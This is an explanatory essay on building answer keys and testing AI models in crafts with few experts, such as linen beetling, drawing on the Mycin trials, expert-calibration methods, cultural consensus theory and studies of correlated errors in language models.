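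In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), a program recovered complete knowledge of a company's data tables in 94.9% of 864 simulations, but the employees it interviewed were language models too. The researchers had given those simulated employees the facts to be found, so the test shows that the program can collect scattered information, but not that it can draw out what a real employee struggles to say. *Interviewing silicon experts* (Fang, Bazilinskyy and Martens) uses model-generated personas because real experts are scarce. This may help an interviewer prepare questions for Sam, but the personas' answers shouldn't be used in a key.

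A second model helps as a marker only if it makes different errors from the first. Cho and colleagues got similar results when xAI's Grok rated the replies, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favouring its own style, but both models could still overvalue praise. Models can also miss the same things. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), people found nine themes in a set of interviews, including three that neither tested version of GPT-4o found.

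Without consulting another expert, an evaluator can keep the model's guesses out of the answer key by linking every answer to the moment in the recording where the expert gave it, and removing any answer without a link. The evaluator can also run a control without one, by giving the assistant advice about another fabric instead of the guide to beetling. If the assistant scores as well with that advice, the test probably isn't measuring knowledge of beetling.

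A stronger safeguard is to test the guide on decisions that the expert has already made but the model has not seen. Before the model writes its guide, the evaluator sets aside the records of several rolls. A newcomer then uses the guide to predict what Sam did at each point. Setting aside whole rolls is better than setting aside scattered decisions, because otherwise the guide could draw on what Sam did an hour later with the same cloth. Cho and colleagues could have run a similar test, since an expert had replied to each of the 122 unseen mistakes, but in their main comparisons they rated the quality of replies rather than how well each guide predicted what the expert would do.

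Suppose there are 50 such decisions and Sam let the engine run in 35 of them. Always predicting "carry on" would be right 70% of the time, so a guide has to do clearly better. If newcomers using a general textile handbook get 37 right and those using the guide get 44, the guide has probably captured something about how Sam works. But with only 50 decisions, a score of 44 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The evaluator should also look separately at the 15 cases where Sam intervened, because those are the ones a learner would ask about.

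Nobody has to judge the advice in this test. If the guide and the assistant shared a textbook error, it would show up as a wrong prediction wherever Sam did something else. But the test measures only agreement with Sam, so a guide that recommends needless rewinding will still score well if Sam rewinds needlessly too.

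## How far can a few remaining experts be trusted as judges?

An evaluator who relies on Sam, or on one or two experts like him, has to find out how well they judge, preferably with a method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The builders of Mycin, a program that advised doctors on treating infections, faced this problem in the 1970s, even though they had plenty of specialists to ask.

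### The specialists who judged Mycin

Mycin's developers counted the program's advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both later turned out to be wrong. Their chapter, *The Problem of Evaluation*, explains why they didn't use patient outcomes instead. Some patients die of a severe infection despite the best treatment, and others recover despite the wrong antibiotic. The laboratory may also eventually grow a rare bacterium that no specialist would have expected.

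In their first study, Mycin's developers had five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford, their own university, review the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. The doctors approved of just under 75% of it. The developers had wanted 90% before letting doctors use the program. They improved Mycin and tried again with ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, but approval stayed at about 75%. These reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and one doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Nobody knew how much of a human specialist's advice they would have approved.

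Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. They gave written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to Mycin, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had received to the resulting prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions marked all 100 prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They didn't know that a program had written some of them.

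| Source of the prescriptions | Share the specialists approved | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 0 or 1 of 10 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

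Mycin's 65% was lower than its earlier scores, which were for a different disease, but it was the highest in the trial. Probably no one could have reached the 90% target. Mycin got 52 approvals out of 80, just ahead of the best Stanford specialist's 50. In a later analysis, the developers also used the other judges' marks to score each of the eight judges' own preferred treatments, where the treatment matched a prescription on the list. The judges averaged 70%, and four of them beat Mycin. They may have had an unfair advantage, because they could read the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

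Pairs of judges agreed about a prescription only 59% of the time. They would have agreed about half the time if they had approved prescriptions at random at the same overall rate of 54% (428 of the 800 they marked between them). The developers checked whether a few awkward cases, unusually strict judges or rival schools of thought explained the disagreement, but none accounted for much of it. An evaluator with only one of these specialists could not have seen that they disagreed.

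The judges' approval also didn't measure whether a treatment would have worked. One Stanford specialist chose drugs that covered the actual cause in all ten cases but had the lowest approval of the five, 42.5%, while the specialist with the highest approval missed a cause once. The judges weren't necessarily mistaken, since they could reasonably mark a doctor down for prescribing too many drugs or ignoring other likely causes.

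### Grading a judge without the right answers

The judges also contradicted themselves. In 22 instances, a judge gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient, and in another 15, a judge rejected a treatment identical to the one they had recommended. Some judges had probably considered the dose, despite instructions not to. An evaluator can spot such contradictions without knowing the right treatment.

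David Weiss and James Shanteau introduced the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index in 2003. They reasoned that a good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly when the same case comes up again. The index divides a judge's discrimination between cases by the judge's inconsistency on repeated cases.

Suppose an evaluator asks three people to score the same three pieces of beetled linen out of ten. One piece is poor, one middling and one fine. A week later, the same people score the pieces again in a different order. All the scores here are invented.

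| Judge | Poor cloth | Middling cloth | Fine cloth | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetler | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Misinformed buyer | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 1, 3 | 18 | 0.67 | 27 |
| Visitor | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The beetler's average scores for the three cloths are 2, 5 and 8, and the overall average is 5. To get discrimination, you square each cloth's distance from the overall average (9, 0 and 9), add the squares, multiply by the two viewings and divide by one less than the number of cloths, which gives 18. To get inconsistency, you square each of the six scores' distance from its own cloth's average, add the squares to get 6, and divide by 3, the number of scores minus the number of cloths, which gives 2. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 9.

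The visitor's scores vary more between viewings than between cloths, so the visitor's low index correctly indicates a poor judge. But the buyer, who ranks the cloths in reverse order, has an index three times as high as the beetler's, because the buyer applies a wrong rule very consistently and the index doesn't measure whether the rule is right. A language model judge that always gave the same output for the same input would be an extreme case. Its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite, even if it judged linen badly.

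On tasks with known answers, the index tracks accuracy to some extent. When twelve experienced golfers putted at a target, the index ranked them using only how far each ball travelled. That ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy, where 1 would mean the same order. For students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. In each task, everyone was trying to reach the same result and had a fair idea of what it was.

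A study of flying was less encouraging. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather-related scenarios. The groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps hours in the air teach pilots little about judging weather, or perhaps the geography students were consistent about the wrong things. We can't tell which from the index alone, so it is better for ruling judges out than for certifying them. If Sam gave the same piece of cloth a 3 on Monday and an 8 on Friday, an evaluator would have good reason not to base an answer key on his scores.

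### Questions with known answers

The only way to detect a judge who is consistently wrong is to compare some of their answers with the truth. Roger Cooke's classical model does this by mixing the questions that matter with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the evaluator knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't. In beetling, an old mill ledger might supply the weight of a finished roll or the hours it spent on the engine. The expert usually gives three numbers for each question: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.

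The method first scores how well these ranges match reality. Over ten questions, the truth should fall below the range 0.5 times on average, in its lower part 4.5 times, in its upper part 4.5 times and above it 0.5 times. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula, which starts from

2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here n is the number of questions, p is the expected share of answers in each of the four bands, s is the actual share, and Σ means adding up the results for the four bands. Comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

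Suppose one beetler's answers fall into the four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The formula gives 0.89 and the probability is 0.83. For a second, overconfident beetler, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, the formula gives 15.0 and the probability is about 0.002. The evaluator multiplies each probability by a measure of how narrow the beetler's ranges are, because saying that a roll takes between one hour and a thousand is safe but useless. If the overconfident beetler scores 2 for narrowness and the other scores 0.5, the products are about 0.004 and 0.41. The better-calibrated beetler then gets 99% of the weight when the evaluator combines their answers to the questions that matter. The evaluator can also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold.

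Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that used the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. The panels had between four and 21 experts. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. Because that test favors performance weighting, Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, averaging over every way of dividing the questions. Performance weighting still did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But its typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and in one study it did less than half as well as equal weighting.

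The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. An evaluator who mainly needs an accurate picture of the experts' uncertainty might prefer equal weights.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time and found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this test is biased. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If you remove one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head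 causes the opposite error. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the method and has a stake in the answer. An exhaustive comparison by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues favoured performance weights.

It also matters whether experts are asked for full ranges or single best guesses. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) advises never averaging single best guesses, because wild errors are common enough to spoil the average and adding experts makes matters worse. Adding experts helps when they give full ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that combining experts' ranges and then taking the middle value improved on combining their middle values directly, by 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights.

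Weighting experts can't help much when they all err in the same direction. Nane and Cooke analysed a study in which 20 ice-sheet experts answered 16 calibration questions. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell relative to each expert's range, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the truth was at or beyond the top of the range for 18 of the 20 experts. Two beetlers who learned from the same master could easily share such errors, and their agreement would then also mislead anyone using it to infer the right answers.

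If only one beetler is left, there are no other experts to weight his judgments against, but ten calibration questions could still show whether he is overconfident. The questions would cover only facts that somebody had measured, so they could miss some of his skill. Sam might be hopeless at guessing the weight of a roll but excellent at feeling when its edge is too dry.

### Reputation and shared convictions

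An evaluator without calibration questions will probably choose judges by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this approach at six workshops with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The experts rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions about their subject, then answered five to ten of them.

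The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even at workshops where most participants had met only through introductions of about a minute. But these ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Correlations between how highly experts were rated and how close they were to the truth ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 for their initial answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 for their final ones. None was statistically significant.

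Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so it could have missed a modest link between reputation and accuracy. Five of the six final correlations were in the expected direction, so reputation may predict accuracy slightly. Discussion was more useful, since people became more accurate on average after comparing answers and talking about what the questions meant. Cooke, writing in the magazine Resources, also reports that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

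Experts across a whole craft can also share a belief that is wrong, or at least one they cannot demonstrate. Many violinists believe that the instruments Antonio Stradivari and other Italian masters made about 300 years ago are better than anything made today. For *Player preferences among new and old violins* (2012), Claudia Fritz, Joseph Curtin and colleagues had 21 experienced violinists wear dark goggles in a hotel room and try three new violins and three old ones, two of them by Stradivari. The most popular violin was a new one, and the least popular was a Stradivari. Only eight players chose an old violin as the one they would most like to take home.

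Critics pointed out that a hotel room is nothing like a concert hall, that the players had little time with each violin, and that three old instruments were too few to represent the rest. The terms of the loan also prevented the researchers from adjusting the old violins to sound their best. Fritz and colleagues answered some of these objections in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014). Ten well-known soloists each tried the violins in two 75-minute sessions, one of them in a 300-seat hall. Six chose a new violin to replace their own on a hypothetical tour, and the soloists' guesses about which instruments were old were no better than chance.

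Twelve violins are still a small sample, and the researchers had picked the six new ones from a larger group. Some players say it takes months to learn to get the best from an old instrument, and an afternoon trial can't rule that out. But the trials undermine the idea that an expert can pick up an old Italian violin and immediately recognise that it is better.

The soloists could still be excellent judges of individual violins, so an evaluator could put their blind ratings in an answer key, but not their general belief about old violins. A mill could similarly test Sam by giving him unlabelled pieces of the same cloth, some beetled for 100 hours and some for 140. If he couldn't tell them apart, the longer time might be only a habit, though it might also make a difference that appears after years of wear.

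### Judging by conversation

When practitioners are scarce, an evaluator may turn to people with interactional expertise, who can talk about the work but not do it. Collins is one such person. He spent over thirty years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research, and he tested his understanding of their field with an imitation game. In this game, a judge from a group reads written answers from a real member and from someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which.

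In a test reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven questions about the physicist's field. Nine other researchers in that field compared the answers. Seven couldn't decide which were the physicist's, and the other two chose Collins's. A linen buyer whose answers were as hard to tell from a retired beetler's would be worth recruiting as an extra judge, at least for matters that people settle by talking.

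The same game could make an AI assistant look much better than it is. A person normally learns to talk like a beetler by spending years with beetlers, watching them work and being corrected, so their fluency is evidence of what else they learned. But a language model can learn the vocabulary and typical opinions from text. In the Igbo tests, models wrote fluently about customs they got wrong. Collins and Thorne would expect a model to fail on questions that a closed group settles in private, but a judge has to think of asking them.

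Conversation also doesn't test whether an assistant's instructions work on cloth. Collins could persuade physicists that he was one of them, but that didn't qualify him to build a detector. Similarly, an assistant might satisfy Sam in an hour's discussion of starch and sheen, then give a learner instructions that ruin a roll of cloth.

### Twelve physicists and six AI systems

Even a full panel of leading specialists can struggle to evaluate assistants in a small field. High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at up to about −140°C, while older superconductors must be kept much colder. Physicists have studied the copper-based kind since 1986 and still disagree about why it works. Newcomers have to learn, mostly from people who worked in the field at the time, which early results turned out to be misleading.

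In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) had 12 specialists write 67 questions, which six AI systems answered in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web, while Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built worked from 1,726 selected papers. Nine of the specialists graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written which. They scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for balance between competing views, for completeness, for brevity and for supporting evidence. Each specialist graded only some of the questions. The comparison used a grade only if the same person had graded all six systems on that question, so a harsh grader would have lowered the scores of all six.

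NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, ranks the custom system second overall and concludes that selected sources work better than the open web. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the rankings suggest. The custom system supported its answers significantly better than all four web-based systems did, but its answers were not significantly more complete than any of theirs. The researchers had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the main competing views, which was one of the things the specialists graded.

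The written comments are more revealing than the scores. All six systems gave a satisfactory answer to a question that called for a specific number, but they did much worse when a good answer had to connect different experiments. For one question about evidence for a leading theory, the best answers included only a few of the ten kinds of evidence the panel expected. Systems missed relevant papers that didn't use the words in the question, even when they had those papers. NotebookLM cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some of these materials without mentioning that later work in its own collection had overturned it. It also made an error that a general physicist might well have missed, naming neutron scattering as a source of evidence on pairing. That technique can't measure pairing, and none of the papers NotebookLM cited mentioned the technique.

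Guo and colleagues don't report how often the graders agreed, so we can't tell whether agreement was higher than the 59% in the Mycin trial. The graders weren't shown the systems' names, but they could still see differences in style, such as NotebookLM's tendency to number the perspectives.

The larger difficulty was that the specialists finished grading in early 2025, and newer models had replaced the tested ones by the time the researchers wrote up the results. Several panel members had noticed that the newer models handled text better, but repeating the exercise would have meant asking the same busy people to grade hundreds of answers again. Someone with less expertise could use the panel's notes to count how many of the ten kinds of evidence a new model mentions, but would probably miss the next false claim about neutron scattering, because no list of expected points can include every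 mistake a model might make.

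## Can correct answers be inferred from agreement when nobody knows them?

Suppose an evaluator finds three retired beetlers, Ann, Ben and Cath, and separately asks each of them the same 200 true-or-false questions about beetling. The evaluator has no answer key but can count how often each pair gives the same answer. If certain assumptions hold, those counts are enough to estimate how much each beetler knows and which answers are right.

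The method comes from anthropologists, who often arrive in a community knowing neither the answers to their questions nor whom to believe. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, set out what researchers now call cultural consensus theory. It makes three assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for everybody.
- People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the answer or happen to guess alike.
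- Each person is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another, which means the questions are equally hard.

In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm.

### Working out who knows what

In this theory, a person's competence is the probability that they know an answer without guessing. Someone with a competence of 0.8 knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so they are right 90% of the time.

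If two people have competences a and b, they both know the answer to a share ab of the questions. On the others at least one of them is guessing, so their answers match half the time. The proportion of matching answers is therefore

ab + (1 − ab)/2

The evaluator can observe the proportion of questions on which two people agree. If each question has two possible answers, doubling this proportion and subtracting 1 corrects for guessing and gives ab, the product of the two people's competences. If each question has L possible answers, the evaluator multiplies the proportion by L, subtracts 1 and divides by L − 1.

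These are invented results for the three beetlers:

| Pair | Matching answers out of 200 | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 172 (86%) | 0.72 |
| Ann and Cath | 156 (78%) | 0.56 |
| Ben and Cath | 163 (81.5%) | 0.63 |

To find Ann's competence, you multiply the two figures that involve her and divide by the one that doesn't: 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.64. Ben's and Cath's competences cancel out, leaving the square of Ann's, so hers is 0.8. Dividing 0.72 and 0.56 by 0.8 gives 0.9 for Ben and 0.7 for Cath.

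Two beetlers would not be enough, because their two competences can't be worked out from the product alone. With four or more, there are more pairs than unknown competences, so a computer finds the values that fit best. Because there are extra pairs, a poor fit shows that some assumption is wrong.

### From competence to an answer key

The evaluator can now weigh the beetlers' votes. Ben is right 95% of the time, so the odds that his answer is correct are 19 to 1. The odds are 9 to 1 for Ann and about 5.7 to 1 for Cath. If Ben says "true" and the others say "false", multiplying Ann's and Cath's odds gives 51 to 1 for "false", against Ben's 19 to 1 for "true", so the probability of "false" is about 73%. When all three agree, the odds that they are right are 969 to 1. An evaluator could put the unanimous answer in the answer key and set the disputed one aside.

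A single competence figure can hide one-sided mistakes. A nervous inspector, for example, might reject almost every bad roll of linen but also a third of the good ones. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) accounts for this, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, by giving each rater a table of how often they choose each answer when a particular answer is true. The program estimates the correct answers, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. AI researchers often use a simpler version with one reliability figure per rater, which is nearly the same as the anthropologists' model.

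### Does it recover known answers?

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students, who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they calculated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The inferred key was wrong on only one question. With just four of the students, two of whom knew little, the method still got 37 answers right. All three errors were on questions that split the four students evenly, where the method had given its answers lower probabilities.

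The one error with all 41 students is more worrying. Most of them believed the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. The calculated probabilities were very close to 0 or 1, so this answer did not look doubtful. Romney and colleagues concede that nobody can guard completely against such errors, and that the method works badly when people "know" wrong answers.

Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, applied the method to readings of elbow X-rays and compared the results with follow-up data on the same cases. They also ran 1,200 simulations. They found that when the raters were highly competent, the method recovered both their competence and the correct diagnoses, even if the raters leaned towards one answer. X-rays suit the method because each reader examines the evidence personally, whereas people who answer from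 memory may all be repeating the same teacher or handbook. An evaluator of beetling could get closer to these conditions by showing the beetlers actual pieces of cloth.

The method can also detect a lack of consensus. Romney and colleagues reanalysed interviews in which 24 people in a Guatemalan town had classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. One underlying pattern explained 69% of the variation in how they agreed, and the next explained only 8%, which is what the theory predicts if everyone draws on the same knowledge. When 23 people said whether each disease needed hot or cold medicine, the two largest patterns explained 23% and 20%. The researchers concluded that these people shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine, so there were no shared answers to infer.

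A consensus can pass this check and still be false. All 24 people said that gastritis was not contagious, but doctors now know that many cases are caused by a bacterium that can spread between people. The consensus gave the right answer to an anthropologist studying what the town believed, but it would have misled someone testing medical advice.

### When two of the three are models

If Ben is the only beetler left, the evaluator might want to add two AI models to have three sets of answers to compare. Suppose each model has a true competence of 0.5, but both learned from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes. Their corrected agreement with each other is 0.81, whereas it would be only 0.25 for independent models of that competence. Ben's competence is 0.9, so his corrected agreement with each model is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

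Applying the same formula to either model gives 0.81 × 0.45 / 0.45 = 0.81, whose square root is 0.9. Ben's estimated competence is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. The method has swapped the scores of the expert and the models.

The inferred key then repeats the models' mistakes. When both models contradict Ben on a true-or-false question, the method puts the probability that they are right at more than 99%, although Ben is right in about 85% of those cases. Ben, whose real accuracy is 95%, would score about 77% against this key, while each model, whose real accuracy is 75%, would score about 95%.

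With only three participants, there are no spare pairs to check the result against, so the evaluator gets no warning. A second expert as good as Ben would help less than one might expect. The two experts would agree with each other at 0.81, as would the two models, and each expert would agree with each model at 0.45. The evaluator could not tell from these figures which pair knows the craft and which shares a textbook. The method would rate all four at about 0.75, and it might even pass the usual check, because the main pattern of agreement would still be roughly four times as strong as the next.

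Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found this reversal in practice. In the experiment, 13 AI agents built on five small open models answered 160 multiple-choice questions. The six agents running on Llama 3.2 got between 43% and 49% right, and the four running on Qwen 2.5 got between 76% and 83%. A majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, but the Dawid–Skene method was right only 50.0% of the time, because it nearly always picked the six Llama agents' answer. Its reliability estimates had a rank correlation of −0.62 with the agents' real accuracy, so it tended to give the least accurate agents the most weight. The same program beat the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused the failure.

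One remedy is to count all the agents built on one model as roughly one vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6% and made the ranking of the agents almost correct, but it worked because the largest group happened to be weak. Berti-Equille repeated the test on hundreds of smaller pools of the same agents. The remedy helped in 98% of the random pools where the largest group was not the most accurate, and did harm in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate. Neither of the two statistics tested was enough to distinguish these cases without known answers.

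Having a few known answers improved accuracy more than any of this. Picking the agent that did best on 20 known answers gave an accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for the adjusted vote. An evaluator with an old mill ledger may therefore gain more from 20 reliable entries than from better statistical methods.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared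 more errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make the errors in a panel of models less independent.

A model's maker isn't always a good guide to its lineage either. A Google model and a model from the firm Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

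Kim and colleagues also confirmed that an answer key written by one model distorts other models' scores. Models weaker than the one that wrote the key generally scored too high, and stronger models generally scored too low.

Comparisons with random choice somewhat overstate the problem, because some wrong answers tempt anybody. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the remaining models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Even after this adjustment, pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. To try to predict which pairs would fail together, they also compressed the models' answers to unrelated open questions, because two texts compress better together when they share patterns.

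On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose texts were most alike and 0.086 for those least alike. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. An evaluator could use the compression test to choose a more varied panel, but the link is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared some errors.

Models' confidence doesn't reliably reveal when they agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 difficult science questions and found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and some of those questions may be faulty.

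Agreement can still be informative if the models are varied enough. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) picked nine small models that differed in size, subject and family, and asked them 1,560 questions. With one answer from each model, a majority vote was right 63.0% of the time. Weighting the votes by reliability raised this to 72.3% when reliability was estimated from agreement alone, and to 73.0% when it was measured with known answers. With eight answers from each model, the method using agreement alone reached 76.9%, slightly above the best single model's 75.0%.

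Even here, the models shared more wrong answers than they would have if their errors were independent, and the method's average confidence was 99.1%. An evaluator who used its answers as an answer key would have nearly a quarter of them wrong while believing that almost all were right. The questions also covered well-documented subjects such as school science and law, which each model had probably learned a good deal about, but nine varied models might know equally little about a drying edge on a roll of linen.

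### A benchmark with no key at all

Some researchers have built whole benchmarks on agreement. In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), twelve models write short paragraphs with blanks. Each paragraph should be true whether the blanks are filled with terms from one subject or from a very different one. For example, one paragraph about following a gradient works for both a bacterium seeking food and a climber seeking a summit. The models then rate the factual accuracy of each other's paragraphs. The program corrects for each rater's general leniency or harshness, finds the main pattern in the ratings, and treats the models that follow it most closely as the best judges of fact.

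The final scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with an expert-written key. That is impressive, but the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the top eight models, the correlation was 0.94. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the models judged any particular paragraph correctly, and someone building an answer key needs those individual judgments to be right.

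Nordfors states that agreement is evidence of truth only if truth is the one thing competent judges have in common. On matters of taste, judges may agree because they share a convention, so the benchmark instead checks whether each judge applies a consistent standard. Nordfors says the weakness of the factual ratings is that judges may share a misunderstanding. In one of three runs, the ratings showed no pattern clear enough to identify the better judges of fact.

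The method also penalises useful dissent. Nordfors simulated a judge that followed the consensus but reversed a fifth of its verdicts, and the judge lost most of its competence rating. Ben's rating would fall in the same way if he disagreed with the textbooks only on the fifth of questions where beetling is unusual, which are the questions where an evaluator most needs him.

### Putting people and models in one calculation

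In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (August 2026) applied consensus theory to people and language models together. They used World Values Survey answers from ten countries on twelve subjects, from religion to corruption, and had ten models answer as if they lived in each country. In some subjects the models received higher competence scores than the people did. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's, and doesn't show that the models knew the culture better.

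They also analysed the models' and the people's answers separately. On both corruption and science and technology, the models agreed with each other more closely than the people did. The models' consensus matched the people's on at least 80% of the corruption questions, but on fewer than half of the science and technology questions. Anyone who saw only the models' answers on science and technology could have mistaken their close agreement for knowledge.

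The number of answers can also mislead. Pothugunta and Lalor used six versions of the prompt for each model, producing 60 sets of answers per country, and five of the ten models belonged to the Qwen family. This matters less in a survey with many human respondents, but if someone added 60 such sets to the answers of three retired beetlers, the models' answers would largely determine what counted as correct. An evaluator can avoid this by inferring the answer key only from people's answers and then marking the models against it.

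### When a craft could use this method

The number of people needed depends on how much they know. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. Settling 99% of the questions with 99.9% confidence takes 12 people if their average competence is 0.8, and well over 30 if it is 0.5. Many of the crafts that most need this method have too few practitioners to use it. Retired makers and experienced buyers could be included if they know enough.

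Open questions make better use of a small group of experts than true-or-false questions do. Romney and colleagues found that about five true-or-false questions were needed to match the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question. If the evaluator asks how many hours a particular cloth needs on the beetling engine, two beetlers are unlikely to give the same figure by chance.

These calculations assume that people answer independently, which is doubtful in a craft where they learned from each other. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist Boster asked Aguaruna people to name the manioc varieties growing in gardens. The study found that women from the same family or residential group had more similar knowledge than unrelated women. Apprentices of one master probably have similar knowledge too. Britain's four commercial hand papermakers in 2019 worked in only two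 places, so they may have represented two traditions rather than four independent sources.

An evaluator should therefore record who taught whom, and if only one master's pupils give an answer, count it as closer to one vote than several. The evaluator should also interview the participants before they meet one another. Discussion made the experts in Burgman's workshops more accurate, but here it would make agreement useless as evidence.

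Inferring answers from agreement also requires each question to have a single right answer. Two workshops might use different amounts of starch because they make different cloth, and both could be right. A method that expects one answer would then rate the smaller workshop's people as less competent. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes versions of the theory that sort people into groups and infer a separate answer key for each. But each group needs enough members, which a craft with six practitioners can't supply. It would be simpler to name the cloth and its intended use in the question.

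Even a large and varied panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make. If twenty Fogbank workers had each said that cleaner material was better, the method would have put that in the answer key with near certainty. The evaluator can at least test the panel's consensus on a few calibration questions, just as they would test a single judge.

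## Can a model be tested on the records that experts left behind?

A panel of beetlers can't correct a mistake they all share, but a mill that noted how each roll turned out would have evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. An evaluator can use such a note as a withheld record, a documented case whose outcome is hidden from the model and then used to mark its prediction. This is similar to the earlier test, except that the model has to predict what happened to the cloth, whereas the guide had to predict what Sam would decide. A model that repeats Sam's mistakes is therefore marked wrong.

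Suppose a mill kept a ledger of 200 rolls. Each entry gives the cloth, the weather, the hours on the engine, any fault the beetler saw, what he did about it, and whether the buyer accepted the roll. The evaluator hides the last column and asks the assistant to predict it. If the buyer accepted 170 rolls, always predicting acceptance would be right 85% of the time, so the evaluator has to look at the rare rejections separately, as with Sam's decisions. An assistant that predicts 24 rejections and gets 15 of them right is only 88% accurate across the ledger, but it finds half of the 30 rejected rolls.

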